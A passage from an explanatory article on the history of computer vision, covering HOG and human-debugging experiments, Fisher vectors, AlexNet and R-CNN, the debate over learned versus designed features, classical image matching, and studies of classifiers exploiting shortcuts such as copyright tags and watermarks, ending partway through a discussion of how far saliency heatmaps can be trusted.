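The workers also tended to do poorly on the same categories as the detectors. Vondrick and colleagues ranked the 20 categories by how often people recognised the inverted pictures and by how well a HOG detector performed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical order. This suggests that people and detectors lacked the same information, though some categories may be harder to recognise in any form.

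### People as detectors

Vondrick and colleagues tested that idea by replacing the learned classifier with people. People recognise objects very well, so if they also fail on HOG pictures, the classifier is probably not the main problem. For each category, they took about 5,000 windows that the parts model had scored highly, about a fifth of which contained the object. Twenty-five workers looked at the inverted version of each window and judged whether the object was there, and the average of their answers was the window's score.

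The workers matched the parts model on cars and did slightly better on chairs. The model had the most room for improvement on cats. The workers did slightly worse than the model on people, which Vondrick and colleagues attribute to a human tendency to see people in abstract drawings. When workers saw the original colour photographs of the chair windows, their accuracy was nearly perfect. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the parts model was probably close to the limit of what HOG allows, and that HOG "may be too lossy" for high-performance detection.

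The gap between people's scores on photographs and on HOG pictures is good evidence that information was lost, but some of the loss comes from HOG discarding detail and some from the inversion failing to show what HOG keeps. The better reconstructions by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the inversion lost a considerable amount, so people might have scored higher with better pictures. As Vondrick and colleagues note in the 2012 version, the experiment also covers only windows that the parts model had already picked out. It can be used to rank people against the model on those windows, but it doesn't measure how many objects people would find in whole images.

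### Features, data or learning algorithm

Parikh and Zitnick call this general approach human debugging in *Human-Debugging of Machines*. Researchers replace one component of a system with people, give them the same input as the component, and measure how much the whole system improves. If the improvement is large, that component is worth working on.

*The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2010) compared people with ten standard learning algorithms. Parikh and Zitnick displayed feature vectors as grids of coloured squares, so that nobody could use their knowledge of what a beach or a cat looks like, and asked people to classify new grids from labelled examples. The best algorithms consistently beat the people, who stopped improving after 4 to 16 examples per category. In separate experiments with the algorithms alone, accuracy on almost all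 of the five datasets depended more on the choice of features than on the choice of algorithm or the amount of data.

The experiments with people in this study are weak evidence about learning algorithms. Parikh and Zitnick included copies of the training grids among the test grids, and people did no better on the copies than on new grids, at 48 per cent, probably because they struggled with the display. Accuracy on another measure of the display's effect also varied, from 34 per cent with coloured bars to 50 per cent with the grids on the same task. The study is better evidence that feature vectors are hard for people to read. Its statistical comparison of the algorithms avoids this problem and points to the features.

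The 2011 study gave people more natural tasks. Parikh and Zitnick divided a parts-based person detector into four stages: extracting features, finding parts, judging their arrangement, and using context while removing duplicate detections. To have people replace the part-finding stage, for example, they cut images into small patches and showed them in random order. Ten people labelled each patch as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, other body part or background. The detector's remaining stages then used these labels as input.

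On 100 PASCAL images, the fully automatic detector had an average precision of 0.46. Replacing machine part detection with human part detection raised average precision by as much as 0.24. Having people apply context and remove duplicates raised it by as much as 0.15, while having them judge how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference. An engineer could therefore leave the arrangement formula alone and work on recognising parts. The experiment was possible because the stages passed each other information that a person could also supply, such as "there is a head here". A network trained end to end has no such agreed points where a person could replace a stage.

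People who labelled patches used their own eyesight as well as their judgement, so the gain of 0.24 does not separate the effect of HOG from that of the templates applied to it. In the same study, Parikh and Zitnick showed people windows in full colour, in grey and as maps of gradient strength with local contrast evened out. Removing colour made little difference, but the gradient maps reduced accuracy considerably, especially on PASCAL. People viewed these maps directly, without an inversion program and before HOG's cells and bins were applied, so some useful information is lost at the first step. They could make up for much of this loss when they saw the whole image instead of a single window, which suggests that better use of context could partly compensate for poor features.

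*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that a parts model for cars did only 1 per cent better when trained on a full dataset than on a third of it. Another HOG-based method kept improving with more data but remained less accurate than the parts model. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015) found that 100 to 200 examples of an object were enough to train an accurate HOG template. It also found that richer models using the same features performed substantially better, so the features were not the only limit on accuracy.

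These studies give good evidence that HOG discarded information detectors needed, but weaker evidence that this loss was the main cause of the detectors' errors. In 2015, Vondrick and colleagues could point to R-CNN, a detector that had improved on parts models by using a trained network's features. Its success supports their advice to build better features, but doesn't show how many of the earlier errors were due to HOG. The network had learned its features from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled images, so R-CNN changed both the features and the data.

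## The 2012 ImageNet contest and the switch to learned features

R-CNN took its features from a network with the same design as the winner of the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. In this annual contest, which began in 2010, programs name the main object in a photograph. ImageNet contains over 15 million photographs from the web, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. The contest uses 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. Li and Krishna (2022) argue in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that much of the progress in object recognition came from researchers pursuing critical problems of this kind.

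The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because many photographs show several things but carry only one label. A program that guessed at random would have an error of 99.5 per cent.

### Fisher vectors

Before 2012, the best published results came from the Fisher vector, an extension of visual words that Perronnin and Dance introduced in 2007. A program computed hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT on a dense grid of patches, combined them into one Fisher vector and gave it to a classifier. A count of visual words records only how many patches are closest to each word, while a Fisher vector also records how those patches differ from the word.

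The program first fits a Gaussian mixture model to descriptors from many training images, treating them as a set of overlapping clouds. Cloud k has a centre μₖ, a width σₖ and a share wₖ of all the descriptors. Its centre serves as a prototype patch. A patch can belong partly to several clouds. For example, if descriptors are single numbers and two equally common clouds of width 1 have centres at 2 and 8, a patch with the value 4.5 belongs 95 per cent to the first cloud and 5 per cent to the second, in proportion to how probable each cloud makes that value.

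For a new image with N patches, the program computes two entries for each cloud and each number in the descriptor:

mean entry = 1/(N√wₖ) × Σᵢ γᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ)/σₖ

spread entry = 1/(N√(2wₖ)) × Σᵢ γᵢₖ [(xᵢ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

Here xᵢ is the value for patch i, and γᵢₖ is the degree to which that patch belongs to cloud k. The entries are rescaled derivatives of the model's log-probability for the image's patches, so they show how to shift and widen each cloud to fit this image better.

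The table shows three made-up images, each with two patches near the cloud at 2. It leaves out the scaling factors and assigns each patch wholly to that cloud.

| Patch values | Word count | Sum for the mean entry | Sum for the spread entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Unlike the word count, the two sums can distinguish these images. Adding over patches is the pooling step. A common setting uses 256 clouds and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, which gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. The program then replaces each entry with the square root of its size, keeping the sign, so that a repeated pattern, such as the bricks in a wall, does not dominate. Finally, it rescales the list to unit length.

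Every entry has an exact definition, but a typical one means only that, for example, the 33rd number of a shortened descriptor was higher than usual for patches near prototype 160.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the winning network, now usually called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels as input. They resized and cropped each photograph and subtracted the average training value from each pixel, but computed no designed features. Five convolutional layers process the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

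| Layer | Filters or units | Inputs to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 million |

The network had about 61 million parameters, which Krizhevsky and colleagues round to 60 million. Only 2.3 million of them were in the convolutional layers. Each filter in the second layer took input from only 48 of the first layer's 96 feature maps, because the network ran on two graphics processors (GPUs) that exchanged results only at certain layers. Each GPU had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

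A network this large can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained it on altered copies of the photographs. They cut random 224×224 patches out of 256×256 images and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. They shifted the colours of each image at random, along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet. They also used dropout, which sets half of the outputs in two of the fully connected layers to zero at random in each training step, so that no unit can rely on any particular other unit.

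The colour shifts, like the gradient formula in HOG, are meant to keep changes in lighting from affecting the output, but they do not give the same guarantee. AlexNet learned from examples of changed lighting, so its output tends to stay the same when the lighting changes but may still vary for a particular photograph.

Some steps inside the network were also designed by hand. For example, AlexNet divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighbouring filters at the same position. This somewhat resembles HOG's rescaling of blocks. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the formula and tuned its four constants on held-out images. This step reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

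### How large the improvement was

The usual comparison for 2012 is between the winner's error rate of 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's 26.2 per cent. The winner got its figure by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. The 2010 contest allows a closer comparison because its organisers released the test labels, so researchers could keep testing new methods on it.

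| Contest data | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, six models averaged | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Two Fisher vector classifiers averaged, published later | 25.7% |
| 2010 | One AlexNet | 17.0% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, several Fisher vector classifiers averaged | 26.2% |
| 2012 | One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| 2012 | Five AlexNets averaged | 16.4% |
| 2012 | Seven AlexNets averaged, two with extra training data | 15.3% |

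Extra data and averaging several networks account for about three points of the eleven-point gap in 2012. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error about eight points lower than that of the best Fisher vector systems. The 17.0 per cent error for 2010 comes from averaging the network's output over ten crops of each test image; with a single crop, it rose only to 18.3 per cent.

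These figures compare whole systems, so they do not show how much of the gain came from learning the features. Krizhevsky and colleagues did find that depth mattered, since removing any middle layer raised the error on the single best guess by about two percentage points. They also give much of the credit to ImageNet, calling a large enough labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient.

### Familiar filters and unfamiliar ones

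Anyone can view the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer as small colour images. Many are striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular direction and width, and others are coloured blobs. Nobody specified either kind, but they resemble the edge and colour filters that engineers had written by hand. The filters on one GPU mostly responded to patterns regardless of colour, while those on the other were mostly specific to colour. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

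Later layers have no such designed counterpart. A filter in the third layer combines 256 maps from the layer below, so a person can learn very little from a picture of its weights. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) treated single units as if they were object detectors. They ran a network of AlexNet's design on about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions that activated a chosen unit most strongly. In the fifth layer, one unit responded to people, another to text, another to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The paper's main display covers a representative sample of six of the 256 kinds of unit in that layer, which is too few to estimate how many of the rest respond to something a person could name.

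The last hidden layer is easier to assess as a whole. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared its 4,096 activations for test images with those for training images to find the closest matches. The matches for a dog or an elephant were other dogs or elephants in a variety of poses, often with very different pixels. A linear classifier needs this kind of representation to put two Samoyeds on the same side of a boundary.

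### From image labels to object detection

According to Girshick and colleagues, people at the contest's 2012 workshop argued vigorously about how far the result would carry over to finding objects in the PASCAL photographs. Girshick and colleagues developed R-CNN to answer that question. An existing program first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, using no knowledge of categories. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227×227 pixels, runs it through the network and takes 4,096 activations as the region's features. A separate linear classifier for each category then scores the region, and a final step removes overlapping detections. PASCAL had too few labelled objects to train such a network from scratch, so they first trained it on ImageNet labels and then continued training it on PASCAL regions, a step called fine-tuning.

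On the 2010 PASCAL images, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7 per cent across the 20 categories, compared with 33.4 per cent for the deformable parts model. A system by Uijlings and colleagues is a better comparison because it used the same region proposals as R-CNN, but computed visual words from SIFT and two colour versions of it. It reached 35.1 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for R-CNN before a final step that corrects the position of each box.

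Compared with the parts model, a much larger share of R-CNN's false alarms were badly placed boxes around real objects, and a smaller share were confusions with other categories or with background, like the patch of water that looked like a car. Girshick and colleagues took this as evidence that the learned features separated categories better than HOG did. Even without fine-tuning, R-CNN scored 44.7 per cent on the 2007 images, against 33.7 per cent for the parts model, so features learned for one task were useful for another.

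Other researchers found the same in many tasks. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) describes experiments with OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet labels. Simple classifiers using its activations competed well with systems that specialists had tuned for each task. The paper concludes that convolutional networks should be "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task". According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the field had switched to learned features within a year or two of the 2012 contest.

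### A parts model written as a network

The new detectors had more in common with the old ones than this history suggests. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) rewrote the parts model step by step as a convolutional network that gives exactly the same scores. Sliding a HOG template over an image is a convolution, so the templates for the whole object and its parts become filters in one layer.

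The step that lets parts move becomes a pooling layer. Ordinary max pooling gives each position the highest score within a fixed window. The parts model gives position p the highest value of

f(q) − d(p − q)

over all positions q, where f is the part's score and d is the cost of moving it. Max pooling is the special case in which d is zero inside the window and infinite outside. Take the earlier head template, which scored 1.0 in its usual place and 2.5 two units away, and suppose it scores lower everywhere else. Max pooling gives 1.0 if the window reaches one unit and 2.5 if it reaches two. The parts model gives 1.3, as before. Its pooling region has no hard edge, and training sets its shape.

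Another layer adds the whole-object score to the part scores. Its filters contain a single 1 for each part, at the part's usual position, and 0 everywhere else. A parts model normally has several versions of each object, such as a car from the side and a car from the front, and a final layer keeps the highest-scoring version. The parts model therefore had an implicit second convolutional layer, whose weights people had fixed at 0 and 1. The construction works for any model for which a program can find the best arrangement of parts exactly in a fixed number of steps, but most convolutional networks cannot be rewritten as parts models.

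Girshick and colleagues then kept the parts model but replaced its HOG features with activations from the fifth layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They measured the results on the 2007 PASCAL images.

| Features | Movable parts | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | None | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Learned | None | 43.3% |
| Learned | 8 | 44.4% |
| Learned, after 3×3 max pooling | None | 45.2% |

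Movable parts added 8.5 points with HOG but only 1.1 with learned features, where a small amount of max pooling worked better than the parts did. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the fifth-layer filters already act as parts, shared by all categories. One filter responded to cat heads, for example, and another to the upper left quarter of a circle. Parikh and Zitnick had replaced the machine with people at the stage of finding parts. The network still seems to perform something like this stage, but nobody has named the parts or can say in advance which filter finds them.

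The table overstates how much the features alone contributed. With the learned features, Girshick and colleagues also used badly placed boxes as negative training examples, which was not standard practice with HOG. Without these examples, the best learned version's score fell from 45.2 to 38.8 per cent, still five points above the full HOG model.

### The dispute over learned features

Many researchers had objected to learned features on grounds other than accuracy. According to course slides from the University of Illinois, early computer vision researchers defined their field in opposition to pattern recognition. They aimed to interpret an image as a projection of a three-dimensional scene, and a classifier fitted to flat patterns seemed to contribute little to that. Yann LeCun, who had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s, took the opposite view. In a talk, LeCun (2009) called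 learning the features "the next frontier". In the abstract of a conference talk, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2012) wrote that every step in the visual hierarchy seemed learnable. In *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, LeCun (2013) argued that the standard recipe, a fixed feature extractor followed by a trainable classifier, had hardly changed since the 1950s.

In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the time of AlexNet. They say the reason given was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues were on the winning side of the argument, and they do not identify the paper. The field was not completely closed to such work, since LeCun's NYU news page announced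 in April 2009 that CVPR, one of the main conferences, would publish his paper on learning local features similar to SIFT.

Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and computation, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which build in human knowledge help for a while but eventually lose to general methods that use growing computing power. He gave SIFT and edge detection as examples of knowledge that vision researchers had discarded. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to handle objects that appear in different parts of the image, so human ingenuity had gone into the architecture and the training data instead of the features. He also objected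 to the enormous amounts of data and electricity that Sutton's approach requires.

AlexNet supports Brooks's factual point. People chose its filter sizes, pooling and normalisation, and the kinds of altered image it trained on, and they lowered its learning rate by hand three times when progress stalled. But this is compatible with Sutton's main claim, because the choices concern images in general rather than what particular objects, such as dogs, look like.

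*Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2013) describes its network as trained from raw pixels. Pete Warden, an engineer who has put many such models into products, makes a related objection to the idea that networks learn from raw pixels. In *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, he points out that a camera has already processed the picture heavily by filling in missing colours, adjusting the white balance and applying gamma correction, a curve that gives dark tones more of the available values. If a scene dims to a quarter of its brightness, the difference between two materials in it also falls to a quarter in the sensor's readings, but only to about 53 per cent after a typical gamma curve. Warden suspects that networks benefit from this, but he offers no experiment to show how much.

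The reviewers' reported complaint was wrong about design, because AlexNet taught researchers a lot about how to build a vision system, including the value of depth and of altered training images. The complaint was closer to the truth about explanation, because the winning network came with no account of what most of its units computed, and its accuracy didn't show this either.

### Where designed features lasted

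Designed features remained in use longest in image matching, the task of finding the same physical points in two photographs. Programs use the matches to work out where the cameras stood and to build three-dimensional models. Csurka and colleagues note that matching, unlike recognition, requires precise locations. The fifth-layer activations in Girshick's parts model were 16 pixels apart, and each one summarised a region 163 pixels wide. They were precise enough to find a sheep but much too coarse to locate a point on a window frame.

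*Deep learning reforms image matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical procedure for matching two photographs. A program finds keypoints in both, usually with SIFT, and pairs each keypoint's descriptor with the most similar one in the other photograph. It then uses a ratio test to discard ambiguous pairs. For example, if the best match has a distance of 0.30 and the next best 0.35, the ratio is 0.86. This is above Lowe's cut-off of 0.8, so the program drops the pair. Many of the remaining matches may still be wrong.

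A geometric check removes most of these errors. If both photographs show the same flat wall, one transformation must map every point in the first to its partner in the second, and four correct matches are enough to calculate it. A method called RANSAC repeatedly picks four matches at random, calculates the transformation and counts how many other matches fit it, then keeps the transformation that fits the most. Wrong matches rarely fit the same transformation, so one calculated from them usually fits few others. If half of the matches are correct, a random set of four is entirely correct about one time in 16, and 72 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one such set.

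This check largely explains why SIFT stayed in use for so long. A matching program can tolerate a descriptor that is often wrong, because a later step with a clear physical meaning removes the wrong matches. Recognition has no equivalent test, since no law of geometry relates a patch of fur to the word "dog". Another reason is that SIFT descriptors can be reused, which saves computation. A thousand photographs form 499,500 pairs, but a program has to compute descriptors only once per photograph.

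Learned methods have nevertheless taken over much of the field since 2020, when SuperGlue showed that a network could match keypoints by comparing all of them across both images. Zhang and colleagues report that the classical procedure often fails under extreme changes of lighting or viewpoint, on surfaces with little texture and on repetitive patterns, but they still call it practical and effective. In *Cross-View Feature Matching*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend designed detectors for real-time work and devices with little computing power, because they are light and interpretable. ORB, a popular choice in industry, finds corners with a quick brightness test, ranks them by the Harris and Stephens formula and describes each patch with a string of bits.

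HOG also remains competitive on at least one narrow task. In *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring*, Woehrer (2026) tested 13 ways of measuring how symmetric an image is about a given line. He graded each method on how well it ranked the true axis above shifted and rotated copies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HOG scored 0.03 below the best method, which used features from a trained network, and ran about 300 times faster on an ordinary processor. The networks in the test had learned their features for other purposes, so one trained to measure symmetry might do better.

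Many newer matching systems replace only some steps of the classical procedure. They may use learned descriptors, for example, but still fit the camera positions with RANSAC, so an engineer can draw the matches that RANSAC keeps on the two photographs and see which are wrong. Pose regressors compute the camera's movement directly from the two images, without producing matches that RANSAC could test or an engineer could inspect.

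## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

An accuracy score shows how often a system is right, but not which parts of a picture its answers depend on. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined this in two systems that label PASCAL photographs. One computed Fisher vectors from SIFT descriptors and gave them to a linear classifier, as the leading systems had done before 2012. The other was a convolutional network similar to AlexNet. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, but the Fisher vector system relied partly on a copyright tag in the corner of some photographs.

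### Dividing a score among the pixels

Both systems give each photograph a score for each category. Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides such a score among the pixels. The result is a heatmap, a picture of how much each region contributed to the decision according to the method. The method works backwards from the output, assigning each unit a part of the score, called its relevance. It then divides that relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. Under the method's conservation rule, the relevances in every layer have the same total, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

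Here is a made-up network with three pixels and two middle units:

```
pixels          A = 2     B = 1     C = 3
middle units    h1 = A + 2B = 4     h2 = B + C = 4
score           2·h1 − h2 = 8 − 4 = 4
```

The first middle unit, h1, contributed 8 to the score and the second, h2, contributed −4, so these are their relevances. Half of h1 came from A and half from B, so A and B each receive 4. A quarter of h2 came from B and the rest from C, so B receives −1 and C receives −3. The totals are 4 for A, 3 for B and −3 for C, which add up to the score of 4. C counts against the category even though it is the brightest pixel.

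In the Fisher vector system, the program divides the score among the vector's entries, then divides each entry's relevance among the image patches that contributed to it, and finally spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels. The resulting heatmaps are rather blurred and break the conservation rule. Suppose two patches contribute 51 and −50 to an entry, for a total of 1. The basic rule would give them 51 and −50 times the entry's relevance, so tiny entries could dominate the heatmap. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues added 100 to the size of the total before dividing. The patches then receive about 0.5 and −0.5 times the relevance, so nearly all of it disappears.

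They kept this version because it did best in a test. They replaced patches with random ones, starting with those the heatmap rated highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced patches in random order, so the heatmaps identified regions that affected it.

For the network, they used a variant that divides twice the unit's relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and minus the unit's relevance among those with negative contributions, so the total stays the same. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of 6 and −2, the basic rule passes back 6 and −2, while the variant passes back 8 and −4.

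### Horses, boats and sheep

The table gives the average precision on the 2007 PASCAL test images and the regions that the heatmaps emphasised.

| Category | Fisher vector | Network | Fisher vector heatmaps | Network heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag in the lower left corner | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, some grass | Outline of the sheep |
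| Mean of 20 categories | 60.0% | 72.1% | | |

The network scored 12 points higher on average but only one point higher on horses, so anyone choosing a horse classifier by score would have thought the two about equal. The lower left corner, where the tag appeared, also stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many horse pictures, so the tag was not peculiar to one photograph.

The tag and the water below a boat are both shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the data but are not part of the object to be recognised. Wool, by contrast, is part of the sheep and so a reasonable clue, although the system made little use of the animal's shape.

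Bach and colleagues also compared the average relevance per pixel outside the box around an object with the average inside it. The Fisher vector system generally relied more on the surroundings than the network did, most of all for boats and aeroplanes. It made little use of the surroundings for cars, bicycles and motorbikes, which all appear in similar streets, so the background did not help distinguish them.

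### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to the same two systems in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's reactions. The researchers found copyright tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test images.

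When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector system no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector system also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but reported one when they pasted in the tag. Changing the suspected cause and seeing the result change is stronger evidence than a heatmap.

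The tag appeared in a fifth of the pictures, so it cannot alone explain an average precision of 80 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a clustering program to group the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found four patterns. The system responded to a horse with its rider, to the tag in upright pictures, to the tag in wide pictures, and to the wooden hurdles at horse shows, where photographers had taken many of the remaining pictures. It therefore did recognise some horses properly, but one cannot tell how many from its score.

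### A documented system with an unknown flaw

The Fisher vector system's formulas and the program that computed them were public, so anyone could have looked up every step. Even so, Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tags went undetected for almost a decade. Samek and Müller (2019) write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that probably nobody had systematically checked the thousands of images for such tags.

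Reading the formulas would not have revealed the problem. The system computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. With 256 clouds and 80 numbers per descriptor, this gives

8 × 2 × 256 × 80 = 327,680 entries.

The lower left quarter alone has 40,960. Training can therefore give lettering in that quarter a large weight without affecting how the system treats lettering elsewhere. Engineers had divided the image into areas because this improved accuracy, and Lapuschkin and colleagues name the division as one reason for the shortcut. Knowing the design helped them explain the flaw afterwards, but no one had foreseen it from the design.

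The case is strong evidence that designed features don't make a whole system transparent. The SIFT descriptors correctly described the patches containing the tag. The mistake was in the final classifier's weights, which were learned from training data. The test images had the same tags, so the mistake raised the benchmark score. Bach and colleagues write that both Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks are generally considered "black box" predictors, and they found the flaw with a technique originally developed for neural networks.

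### Why the comparison does not vindicate the network

Bach and colleagues' two systems differed in much more than the type of feature, so comparing them does not show that learned features protect a system from such shortcuts. The researchers come close to drawing that conclusion when they write that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context.

The Fisher vector system learned only from the 2007 PASCAL training images. The network first learned from ImageNet, which has far more photographs and includes categories such as "sorrel", a chestnut horse, and "zebra". Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's behaviour largely to this training. The network then continued training on the 2012 PASCAL images. If the tag was rarer in those, relying on it would have helped the network less during training.

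The two systems also worked at different resolutions. The Fisher vector system used images up to 480 pixels across, while the network received 227 × 227 pixel crops from images reduced to 256. Bach and colleagues point out that wool is harder to detect at the lower resolution, and the same may be true of small lettering. A fair test would train both systems on the same pictures at the same resolution, but PASCAL is too small for that.

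The network also used a shortcut. The researchers had made each photograph square by repeating the pixels along its border. An aeroplane in flight usually has plain sky around it, so the added strips were plain too, and the network learned to treat plain strips as evidence of an aeroplane. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips with random noise instead, the aeroplane scores fell sharply. Sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score of many pictures without aeroplanes. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and noticed it only after using the clustering program.

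### Watermarks in ImageNet

Learned features can also depend on watermarks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have Chinese lettering across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, used for testing, have this lettering. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised only 48 per cent of the validation cartons, although its accuracy over all categories was 76 per cent. This low score gave researchers a reason to suspect a problem, unlike the PASCAL score for horses.

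Li and colleagues then laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Pictures wrongly labelled as cartons probably explain only part of that fall, because the average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by less than eight points. The lettering also covers part of each picture and may affect other categories. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Larger networks and those trained on more data usually lost less, but all were affected. CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web pictures, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when they had the watermark. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a collection of the kind used to train it.

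Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that the problem affects many classes besides cartons. They added random strings of characters to 998 pictures and checked how well each output of 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese characters affected outputs for objects that have nothing to do with writing, such as "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. With Latin letters, the most sensitive outputs were for classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a legitimate clue.

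They also tried a simple repair. They kept the features of a trained network fixed, ranked them by how strongly they reacted to Chinese characters, and trained a new final layer to classify another set of photographs without using the most sensitive features. Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the features made the new classifier much less dependent on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on its accuracy. This gives engineers some control over a learned representation even if they cannot say what each feature measures, but they have to know about the watermark first.

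Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, a method intended to make it rely less on texture. Adding the watermark lowered its overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 without this training, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests show only that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not that it uses suitable features.

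*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that training data alone cannot in general show which features are shortcuts. If every horse picture had a tag and no other picture did, "contains a horse" and "contains a tag" would fit the labels equally well. Someone would have to add information, for example by erasing some of the tags and keeping the label "horse". The paper adds that in practice such edits cover only some of the shortcuts in a collection. This is true whether the features are designed or learned.

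### How far heatmaps can be trusted

Heatmaps helped expose the horse and carton shortcuts, but a convincing heatmap may reveal little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. One replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. If a heatmap reflects what the original network learned from the correct labels, it should change considerably in both tests.

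Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmap of a bird stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

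After the weights became random, methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value still showed the bird's outline, but with positive and negative values scrambled. In networks with no added constants and the usual non-linear function, the basic rule of relevance propagation gives this same product. In the made-up network above, for example, raising A by 1 raises the score by 2, and A's value is 2, so its relevance is 2 times 2, or 4. A pixel with a value of zero has zero relevance whatever the weights, so the structure of the photograph remains visible in the result.

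The variants that treat positive and negative contributions separately have a more serious problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that the results of many of these variants depend little on a network's last layers, which distinguish between categories. The reason is easiest to see in a rule that passes back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other.

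| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

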